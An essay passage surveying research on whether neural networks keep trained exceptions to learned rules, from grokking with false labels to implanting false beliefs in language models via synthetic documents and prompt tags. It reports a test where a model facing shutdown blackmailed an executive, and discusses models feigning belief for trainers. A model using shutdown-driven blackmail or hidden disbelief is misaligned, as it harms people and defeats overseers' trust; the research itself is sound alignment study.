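Shintani's network is informative because the complete list of its training examples is known, and a wrong rule for the hundreds digit fits every one of them. The failures of small networks like this one do not describe frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, which now prove major theorems. Nobody can go through a frontier model's training data in the same way, so researchers have to test large models from the outside. Such tests show that a model can get strong results and still have odd gaps.

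In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. They also replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, so that a 7 might become a Y. With the symbols, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.92% to 16.14%. Some of the smaller models got A + B right but B + A wrong for about a fifth of all pairs. Many models got worse at four to six digits and then better at eight to ten, which is hard to explain if they use one procedure for every length.

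Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on sums in ordinary digits raised its accuracy on them from 83.0% to 97.2%, but it got no symbol sums right. Fine-tuning the same model on symbol sums brought its accuracy on those to 30.7%, but its accuracy on ordinary digits dropped to zero.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule. The test that replaces digits with symbols supports this only in part, because it also requires a model to keep track of an invented code, and a person who can add would probably make many mistakes at first. Scores also fell much less for models trained to reason at length. On a measure of correct carrying, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 22.0% to 0.25%, while a version trained on the output of a reasoning model fell from 44.2% to 35.1%.

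By 2026 the typical errors had become easier to explain. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Without tools, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. In most errors, the model either shifted one number sideways before adding or got a carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

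The carrying mistakes looked much like independent random errors. If a model makes a mistake at each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of columns are borderline. If p is 2%, the model gets a 15-digit sum, with about three borderline columns, right 94% of the time, and a 75-digit sum, with about 15, right 74% of the time. Such a model has something close to the general rule but applies it unreliably, which is different from having learned a carry marker.

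Sums that take more steps are not always harder for a model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared three versions of a model from different stages of its training. They got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits merely looked like they would cause a long run of carries.

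Written reasoning makes a large difference on longer inputs. Ni tested three newer models on 44 kinds of number task, from addition to converting fractions, and ran Gemini 3 at both minimal and high reasoning settings. The division between shorter and longer inputs comes from the test, because the companies do not publish what their models trained on.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
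| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

At the high reasoning setting, Gemini 3's performance barely dropped on longer inputs, but it used about 21 times as much text and did slightly worse on shorter inputs. On longer inputs, reasoning helped about three times as much with carrying out procedures as with reading and comparing numbers. This fits the idea that writing out steps helps a model keep track of carries and columns.

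Tools help even more with plain addition. In Bie and colleagues' tests, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer. It usually wrote a short program to compute the sum, and it made mistakes when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

A model that can run code meets Yudkowsky's condition that the general skill must extend far beyond training. Running code also creates a new way for a trained exception to fail. Suppose fine-tuning has taught such a model to say that 222 + 222 = 555. If the model uses code to compute the sum, the code returns 444, and the model must disregard that result to answer 555.

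## Modular addition trained with wrong answers mixed in

Researchers can add exceptions to the arithmetic a network learns by putting wrong answers in its training data. They usually call this label noise and treat it as a fault in the data. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, point out that a learner cannot tell random noise from facts that somebody wants it to memorise. Both are training examples that break the rule, and only the person testing the network knows which ones it was meant to learn.

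Most of these experiments use modular addition, which is addition on a clock. A clock with 97 positions has only 9,409 sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so it can learn that 14 comes after 13 only from the sums.

### A rule that arrives late

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on half of the table for division on a 97-position clock. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of having learned the rule until 100,000 steps, and it took almost a million to get nearly everything right. They named this late rise in accuracy grokking. To show how long the delay could be, they had switched off weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly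 at each step. On another task, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples to learn the rule as networks trained with most of the other methods they tried.

In an appendix, Power and colleagues report replacing the answers to up to 3,000 randomly chosen training examples with answers from other examples. Every network memorised all of these exceptions, though it could have learned the rule and ignored them. Up to 1,000 exceptions made little difference to learning the rule. With more, the networks had to train on a larger share of the table to learn it.

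Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimated that small transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight, so an exception that takes about 20 bits to describe would fill roughly 26 weights. They also timed how long networks took to memorise random answers. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of a network's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. The same data take up a smaller share of a larger network's capacity, so larger networks memorise faster. Some of the smaller networks could have memorised the whole training set but learned the rule with no delay, apparently because they learned it before they had memorised the answers.

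### Adding with waves

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, studied exceptions in a simpler network, for which mathematicians can write down weights that solve the task. It has two layers of weights with 500 neurons between them. Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: u has a weight for every possible first number, v for every second number, and w for every answer. Given a and b, the neuron squares u(a) + v(b) and multiplies the result by w(c) to get its contribution to the score of answer c. The network adds up the neurons' contributions to each answer's score and gives the answer with the highest score.

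After grokking, the lists look like waves:

u(a) = cos(2πka/97 + α)

v(b) = cos(2πkb/97 + β)

w(c) = cos(2πkc/97 + γ), where γ = α + β

The frequency k is the number of complete waves that fit round the clock, and it differs from neuron to neuron. The phases α, β and γ set where each wave starts. Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the product of the two waves, and a product of cosines can be rewritten as a sum of cosines. One term in the neuron's contribution to answer c is then

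½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97 + α + β − γ)

The condition γ = α + β removes the phases from this term, which is largest when c is the right answer. The other terms keep their phases, which vary at random across neurons, so these terms mostly cancel out in a large network.

A single neuron could not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. If its frequency k is 1, an answer one place away from the right one still gets 99.8% of the maximum. But this modulus has 48 different frequencies, and adding one cosine of each gives 48 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one.

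The waves depend only on a + b − c, so they work the same way for every sum. The network must use something else to give a wrong answer to one particular sum.

### A third of the answers made false

Doshi and colleagues trained this network on half of the table, about 4,700 sums, after replacing 35% of the answers with random ones. Without regularisation, it learned nearly all of the roughly 1,650 false answers and also got nearly 100% of the unseen sums right. The false answers did not spread to the unseen sums, even though each unseen sum shared its first number with an average of about 17 falsified sums and its second number with another 17.

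The researchers then measured how close each neuron's weights were to a single pure wave. The neurons fell into two groups, one strongly wave-like and the other not. When they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least wave-like, the network steadily stopped giving the false answers but still got the unseen sums and the true training sums right. When they started with the most wave-like, it began to fail on the unseen sums first and kept giving the false answers for longer. In this network, the rule and the exceptions were largely in different neurons.

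The network also still computed the true answer to the falsified sums. Its scores for such a sum had two peaks, a higher one at the false answer and a lower one at the true answer. This is a little like the system that a commenter on *AGI Ruin* imagined, which does correct arithmetic internally but outputs 555 when its trainers ask. The resemblance is limited because the clock network does nothing with an answer after giving it, so it cannot use the true answer in a plan or the false one in a longer sum.

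The test also makes it easy for exceptions to survive. The unseen sums come from the same table as the training sums, so this is a held-out test. The network only has to reproduce the false answers on the exact inputs it trained on, because each sum can be presented to it in only one way.

### How weight decay erases the exceptions

Doshi and colleagues' network did not always reproduce the false answers, even for the sums that had them in training. With moderate weight decay, it learned only some of them. With three times as much, it gave the true answer to nearly all the falsified sums, although every step of training had used the false answers and none had used the true ones. It scored 100% on the unseen sums and about 65% on the training data, because 35% of the answers there were false.

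During training with weight decay, the network first learned the rule and the exceptions together. Later its training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65% as it lost the exceptions. This is probably because a wave-like neuron improves the answers to thousands of sums, while the weights that store one exception improve only one answer and so do less to offset the penalty on their size. Other forms of regularisation also counteracted the false answers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their outputs. When the training set covered enough of the table, the network corrected some of the false answers even without explicit regularisation.

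This result is the best evidence in these experiments for the fragility that Yudkowsky predicted, though the cause is different. He expected an exception to fail on new problems because it conflicts with a general skill. Here the exception failed on the trained problem itself, under a penalty that the researchers chose and could have lowered. They weren't trying to protect the false answers, whereas trainers who wanted the exception would be.

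Such trainers might not be able to do without regularisation, however. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a wider network on 80% of the sums on a 113-position clock, with a tenth of the answers false. They compared four levels of weight decay:

| Weight decay | True training answers | False training answers | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | wrong |
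| 0.0001 | learned | learned | right |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | right |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | wrong |

Without weight decay, this network memorised everything and never learned the rule. One difference from Doshi and colleagues' experiment is the measure of error that training reduces. Doshi and colleagues mainly used the squared difference between the network's scores and the ideal ones. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual choice for language models, which depends on the probability the network gives to the training answer. Doshi and colleagues also needed much more regularisation when they tried cross-entropy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, only one of the four settings kept both the rule and the exceptions. Five times as much weight decay as in that setting erased the exceptions.

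### Larger networks and more false answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks with between 17 and 4,097 neurons on half of the sums on a 113-position clock. As the networks grew, their accuracy on unseen sums fell until they reached the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training answers, including the false ones. Accuracy rose again beyond that size. Near the threshold, a network has hardly any capacity left for the rule after storing the false answers, whereas a much larger network has room for both. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks.

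Liu and Lu also found that the networks began to learn the false answers before the true ones, even though only the true answers follow a rule. Wang and colleagues traced this to coincidences in the table. At the start of training, learning one example helps the network learn another if both have the same answer and the same first or second number. Two true sums never meet both conditions, because changing only one of the numbers changes the answer, as with 5 + 8 and 5 + 9. A random false answer will sometimes match the answer to another sum with the same first or second number. If a tenth of the answers in a complete table are false, a false answer has about two such matches on average and a true one about 0.2.

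The network learns a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones only briefly. Liu and Lu saw the same pattern when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 5% of the labels false. After one pass through the data, it had learned 10.9% of the false labels and 2.9% of the true ones. After the second pass, it had learned 6.5% of the false labels and 46.3% of the true ones. Both experiments used all the training data for each weight update. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear when training uses small batches, as it usually does.

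### Recovering a rule from a network that gets the sums wrong

When enough of the training answers are false, these networks fail on unseen sums. Liu and Lu tested whether such a network had failed to learn the rule or had learned it while other parts of the network were masking it. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its list of answer weights and kept only that frequency in all three of its weight lists, a step they call frequency filtration. Even when 80% of the training answers were false, the filtered network got nearly all the unseen sums right. A second network, made from the deleted parts, reproduced many of the false answers but did poorly on unseen sums.

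The network could learn addition from data in which four answers in five were wrong because the wrong answers were random and so did not agree on any other rule. On a 113-position clock, each sum has 112 possible wrong answers. A rule such as "add, then move on three places" would therefore fit about 0.7% of the training examples, while ordinary addition fits 20%, or 28 times as many. If all the wrong answers had been three places too high, the network would presumably have learned to add and then move on three places.

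Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found a hidden rule in smaller networks, which had 256 neurons and trained on only 30% of the table for a 97-position clock. With no false answers in training, the networks got 99.98% of unseen sums right. Accuracy fell to 92.7% with 5% of the answers false, 55.2% with 10%, and 0.4% with 30%, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then replaced the weights of the networks trained with 30% false answers with ideal waves that had the same frequencies and phases, and accuracy rose from 0.4% to 95.8%. Swaroop also applied this procedure to random weights to check that it was not creating the rule itself.

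Both methods require researchers to know in advance that the rule takes the form of waves. The networks don't apply this filter, and anyone who judged them by their answers would conclude that they couldn't add. But the experiments show that a network can fail on new sums either because it lacks the rule or because the exceptions cause wrong answers even though most of the rule is in its weights.

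Filtering also worked on a transformer, though the effect was smaller. Before filtering, the transformer reproduced all its training answers, true and false, and got 76.8% of unseen sums right. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, it still reproduced 98.1% of the true training answers but only 36.8% of the false ones, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose to 87.8%.

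### The price of storing both

Farné and colleagues worked out mathematically when a learner can both learn a rule and memorize its exceptions. In their model, each example is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and under the rule the correct answer is yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other. A fixed share of the training examples get a random yes or no instead. A learner that can only draw flat boundaries has to compromise between following the rule and fitting the random answers, because the weights that best match the rule don't help it fit those answers. A learner with many more adjustable weights can use some of its capacity for the rule and the rest for the exceptions.

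How well a learner can memorise the exceptions while also learning the rule depends on its design. For one standard method, the right balance between its linear and non-linear parts provably lets it memorise every exception and learn the rule as well as that method ever can. If the linear part is stronger than that, the method learns the rule best with some regularisation, which makes it forget some of the exceptions. An engineer who tuned regularisation only for accuracy on new cases would then weaken the exceptions without meaning to.

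The exceptions slow learning of the rule even with the best balance. To halve its errors on new cases, this method eventually needs four times as much data. An ideal learner given the proportion of random answers, but not which ones were random, would need only twice as much. The theory covers learners whose internal features are fixed before training. Farné and colleagues also trained networks on photographs to tell cats from dogs and memorise random labels for cars. The trade-off between the two tasks was much weaker in deep networks, which learn their own features.

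### How separate the exceptions are

Doshi and colleagues could remove the exceptions by deleting neurons, but this worked less well in Liu and Lu's networks, which used a different function in place of squaring. Deleting the least wave-like neurons improved accuracy on unseen sums, especially when few answers were false, but never nearly as much as filtering did. Filtering after deletion did worse than filtering the whole network, so the deleted neurons must also have held part of the rule. Liu and Lu concluded that the rule and the exceptions are mixed together in the same neurons, even though the two have different frequencies.

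*Reason to Rote* (2025) suggests that small language models mix the rule and its exceptions even more closely. The models it describes were trained from scratch on four-digit addition with some false answers. When a model gave a memorised false answer, its mechanism for ordinary addition was still working, and the false answer depended on it. The model had spread the exception across its representations of the input and the intermediate results, and neurons in the later layers then changed the output.

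This makes an exception harder to remove cleanly and may also make it easier to break by accident. If a false answer depends on the intermediate steps of the real calculation, anything that changes those steps could restore the true answer. The experiment did not test this, because these models answered without written working and every question had the same form.

### Exceptions that follow a pattern

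A network can only memorise random exceptions, because they have no pattern to generalise. An exception that a developer wanted, such as accepting correction, would apply to a whole class of cases. Power and colleagues ran one experiment closer to this. They built a table for a 97-position clock in which the answer was x ÷ y if y was odd and x − y if y was even. The network saw only symbols, so it had to learn from the examples which values of y went with which operation. It learned to fill in the missing entries, and so extended both rules to new cases. But each value of y came with many examples, and neither rule was rare enough to count as an exception to the other.

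A network's design can also make an exception spread. Liu and Lu tried a network that used the same weights for the first and second numbers, so it had to give a + b and b + a the same answer. It could not memorise all the random false answers, because sums such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 sometimes had different answers. When the researchers gave both sums in a pair the same false answer, a wide enough network memorised all of them. Teaching this network a false answer to 3 + 5 would also teach it that answer to 5 + 3.

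It is less clear what a network does in a region of the table where it has no examples. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports an experiment on modular addition that left every sum in a square block of the table out of training. Networks made mistakes inside the missing block, even with settings that normally lead to grokking. The wave-like rule therefore seems to depend on having training sums nearby, which a random half of the table always provides.

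An experiment on patterned exceptions could combine these designs. Researchers could give one small block of the table its own rule, such as "add the two numbers, then add 3", and leave some of the block's sums out of training. If the network applied the block's rule to the omitted sums, it would have learned the exception as a rule. Ordinary answers to those sums would mean that it had only memorised the examples. Varying the block's size would show how many examples a network needs before it extends an exception to new sums.

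## Language models taught false facts

A language model, unlike the clock networks, can use an answer in a calculation, a computer program or an argument, so a falsehood that trainers implant in it has more chances to cause errors. In the thought experiment, evidence, conflict with other beliefs and the greater usefulness of ordinary addition all work against the exception. Experiments with false facts roughly test whether an implanted falsehood fails on unfamiliar problems and whether further thought removes it.

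### Editing one fact at a time

Changing particular facts in a trained model is called knowledge editing. Researchers usually represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. An edit might change a person's nationality from American to British. If the model uses the new fact as it uses its other knowledge, it should also name London as the capital of that person's country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), called such consequences ripple effects and found that the prominent editing methods they tested often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

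Edited models also do worse on consequences that are further removed from the edited fact. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the edited models in Cohen and colleagues' tests did worst on questions that took two steps of reasoning, and another group found that performance fell further as the number of steps rose from two to four.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation based on gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to state that fact. An edit to one fact is more likely to affect another if their gradients point in similar directions. Edits therefore spread according to how the weights store facts, which may not match the logical links between those facts. An edit can miss a real consequence, such as the same fact in another language, and still change answers that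 should have stayed the same. Some newer methods, such as *ChainEdit* (2025), use logical rules to extend an edit to its consequences.

### A false fact with a story around it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply a model can believe a false fact. By a deep belief they mean one that behaves like the knowledge a model picks up in its original training. They chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

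| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from their constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the model's training data ended | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |

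For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. The description can settle questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of Earth's year.

They implanted most of the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and compared three methods. The first was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

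The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the weights directly. It looks for a layer of the network that holds the existing fact and changes it so that the subject leads to the new object. It allows only changes that preserve the layer's response to a large sample of Wikipedia text. This is close to what Yudkowsky's imaginary trainers want, which is to change one answer and leave everything else alone. AlphaEdit can handle only short statements, so the researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and made a separate edit for each.

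The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that present the claim as true. A language model first lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then lists ideas for specific documents of each kind, and finally writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a set for one claim cost about $80 to generate.

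The researchers included the web pages to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Models trained only on the synthetic documents did this too often. One that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio might mention it in advice about a career in healthcare policy. The researchers also began every synthetic document with the same tag, without training the model to produce it, so that the model would associate talking about the claim with the tag. Together these measures greatly reduced the unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them.

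### Using the fact

To measure how far each claim spread, Slocum and colleagues gave the models practical tasks, asked them about the claim's consequences, and had them make rough numerical estimates that depended on it. One false claim was that bakers heat ovens to 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, suggest safety rules for a bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one.

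Prompting and SDF both got the models to use the false claims in all these ways, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. On the practical tasks, models used egregious claims less, but the claim about gravity still affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

One subtle claim was that an invented researcher, Elena Marconi, had discovered that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked for help with a failing trading program, the SDF model wrote those ratios into the code and cited Marconi's research. It also estimated that graduate programmes combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States earned about $53 million in tuition and another $12.7 million from research partnerships, and it attributed their growth partly to the supposed discovery. The AlphaEdit model estimated tuition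 income at $23.4 million and did not mention the discovery.

A model can also learn to state a claim without learning to use it. Slocum and colleagues varied how much the training documents differed from one another while keeping their number at 40,000. When all the documents were paraphrases of the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with more varied documents, but much worse on questions about the claim's consequences. Training on varied documents seems to connect the claim with more of what the model has learned. The documents were all in English, but the model answered in line with the claim just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

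These results are evidence that an implanted falsehood can become more than a memorised reply. They are weaker evidence that models work out the consequences themselves, because the descriptions included some of the claim's implications and the documents could have included many more. The documents probably contained nothing close to an estimate of tuition income, but they may have discussed oven safety.

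### Defending it

The researchers then challenged the claims. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models often went back to the truth, but for most kinds of claim, SDF models gave only slightly fewer false answers than before.

In the real Kansas vote, 59% of voters rejected the amendment. The SDF model had learned that it passed by 52% to 48%, and still gave that result after the warning. When the researchers showed it a text containing the false result and asked what was wrong, it raised a minor objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, but repeated that the amendment had passed. It also repeated this throughout a four-turn debate with another language model that argued against it.

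The false claim about gravity held up less well. Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Under the false law, the force is proportional to 1/r³, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. After SDF, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The correct law was evidently still in the weights, and the kind of question affected which law the model used.

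Neither prompting nor SDF did well on egregious claims in general when the researchers showed models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. The false law of gravity was probably difficult because it conflicts with much of what a model has read about astronomy, while the Kansas result conflicts mainly with reports of a single vote. Under an inverse cube law, for example, a slight nudge would send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling towards its star or away from it.

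Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would last. Before training, they measured the probability the original model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. On most measures, this probability accounted for close to 60% of the variation in SDF's success. Egregious claims also needed more varied training data. One such claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" comments, which reviewers then obey. Training repeatedly on 2,000 documents, instead of on 40,000 different ones, cut the model's agreement with this claim on open questions from 80% to 50%.

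When researchers pointed out known facts that contradicted a claim that SDF models had been taught, the models often replied vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding, and kept both the claim and the fact. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* had expected a capable system to notice conflicts between its beliefs and drop whichever was easiest to change, but SDF models mostly did not do this.

Direct evidence had more effect. When the researchers set up a fictional web search that returned the true account, SDF models gave far fewer false answers. Models seem to defer to authoritative text they have just read rather than simply recognise the truth, because an untrained model changed its answers about as much when the search returned the false account. An implanted claim could disappear from the answers of any model that looks things up.

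Slocum and colleagues also considered whether SDF models were only pretending to believe the false facts. For comparison, they told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, the ordinary model gave up subtle claims and false events from before the cutoff more readily than the SDF model did.

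Whether the training involves pretending also matters. Labelling every document as false made little difference, except with egregious claims. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend, it stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role, not how it ordinarily answers. This is a mild version of a worry from the thought experiment, that a system could learn to say 555 for its trainers while still using 444 itself.

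### Longer reasoning and larger models

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would drop the false claims if it reasoned more. They used SDF on Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question in increasing depth, or to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day. They also set exact limits on how much it wrote. In every case they told it to look for contradictions and question how reliable its knowledge was. None of this consistently reduced its agreement with the false claims. In one answer, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

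The model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction than it may seem. The test used six claims, and the two egregious ones were about cake temperatures and programmers' comments. A person can check 222 + 222 by counting, but can't use reasoning alone to find out what professional bakers do. The claim about gravity would have been a better test, because a model could compare its consequences with known orbits. The reasoning was also fairly short, because the researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, after which the model only repeated itself. They add that developers may not have trained current models to question their own firm beliefs, and that later training might change this.

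Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models accepted the false claims as firmly as smaller ones, or more firmly. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which the researchers trained on conversations instead of documents, the largest model accepted them most firmly. Larger models may learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning. Greater capability can therefore help a model learn an exception, at least when the exception is a fact the model cannot easily check.

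### Looking inside the model

Even if a model always gives the false answer, it might represent the claim internally as false. To test this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers inside a network as it processes a statement. They trained the probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. After prompting or SDF, the probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, though less often for the most egregious claims.

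Prompting alone made these probes classify false claims as true, even though prompted models abandon such claims easily, so passing this test is not strong evidence of a lasting belief. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, missing only the false events after the cutoff and three of the five false events before it.

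A model can represent a claim differently from true claims without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe seemed to partly detect how normal a statement sounded. It also responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the moon, which is closer to what we would expect if the model did not fully accept the claims.

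### A tag that makes any claim true

SDF needs a new round of training for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. Each training document followed the tagged fact it supported, and the documents covered many different facts. The researchers then put new facts between the tags. They wanted to teach the model a general rule for adopting exceptions rather than the exceptions themselves.

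The researchers wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, so they counted an answer as a failure if it used the fact but explained that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, or about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. An appendix gives lower rates when answers that cite the prompt are left out, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000.

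The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so this is closer to a held-out test than an out-of-distribution one. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate without citations started much lower, at about 0.16 with 100 training facts, but reached about 0.6 with 4,000. The ability to adopt a new false fact therefore carried over to facts from other sources, though less well.

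The model was also easier to talk out of these beliefs than out of those from ordinary SDF. In one test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false fact after both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Models that had received SDF on a single fact did so more often. The rate was again low for egregious facts. It was also low for events after the cutoff, perhaps because the model had no knowledge of them and so attributed them to the prompt.

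Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to stop the model from citing the tag. After this, it kept to the false fact through both challenges in 55% of conversations. But they acknowledge that the training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believed. The reward favoured answers that looked like belief, so it is hard to tell whether the model believed the fact or was playing a role without saying so.

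The researchers looked for signs of hidden disbelief with a method that translates activity in the network's middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often just after a false fact in the tag than after a true one. In the trained model, they were almost equally rare after both. However, training had also made these words much rarer after untagged false statements in the prompt. The trained model may partly have lost its general tendency to flag falsehoods, which would make the rarity of these words after tagged false facts weaker evidence against hidden disbelief.

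Sutradhar and Roger found another side effect when they asked models whether invented things, such as "orrenite" or "the Ondari River", were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that they were. Models trained with SDF on one false fact gave 34.3%, and the model with the tag gave 11.6%. Their confidence in real things barely changed. Learning one false fact had made the models more likely to accept unrelated inventions, so the effect spread beyond the fact's logical consequences.

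Results from a larger model complicate the finding that size helps. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It followed the tag while keeping track of where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models could be harder to convince, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts.

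They also put a goal in the tag of this larger model, after the same reinforcement learning. In the test scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Without an added goal, the assistant used the affair to pressure the executive in 11 of 60 runs. It did so in 23 runs when instructed to put business results above ethics, and in 14 when the tag stated as a fact that this was its goal. The samples are small, but getting a model to accept a description of its goal seems to be different from giving it the goal.

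### False arithmetic

One of Slocum and colleagues' nine egregious claims was that mathematics varies by location, so that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and π ranges from 3.14 to 3.17. They discuss the results for this claim only together with those for the other eight. Unlike Yudkowsky's example, the claim does not specify a wrong answer to any particular sum, so a model could repeat it and still do all its own arithmetic correctly.

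A failed experiment by Sutradhar and Roger is closer to the 555 case. Before settling on documents, they tried to collect examples of a model reasoning confidently towards a wrong answer. Only 3% of the original model's attempts were usable, because it kept solving the problem correctly. A stronger model reached 6%, but it also found the right answer and then contradicted itself. The researchers next took responses from a partly trained model and kept those that did not backtrack. Most responses passed this filter, but they reasoned correctly and then switched to the wrong answer at the end without comment. Training on them raised the belief rate only from 0.30 to 0.39. A model that learned 555 this way might work out 444 every time and write 555 on the last line. It would then probably use 444 whenever the sum was one step in a longer calculation.

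SDF worked best for plausible claims with a consistent story around them. Editing a fact in isolation rarely changed what the model believed about its implications, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the easiest to dislodge. The sum 222 + 222 = 555 contradicts arithmetic that a model uses constantly. Nobody can write a consistent story for it either, because no version of addition can change just a few sums and still give the same total however the numbers are grouped. The documents would have to contradict one another or change nearly all of arithmetic.

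Accepting correction may be easier to teach in this respect, because it contradicts no fact about the world, and a developer can write a coherent account of an AI that accepts it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models should follow. But Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims, and they note that values and larger systems of belief might behave differently. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives some evidence on trained opinions. Fine-tuning models on liberal or conservative conversations produced a political shift that weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

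## Why wider capability might break learned values, and the replies

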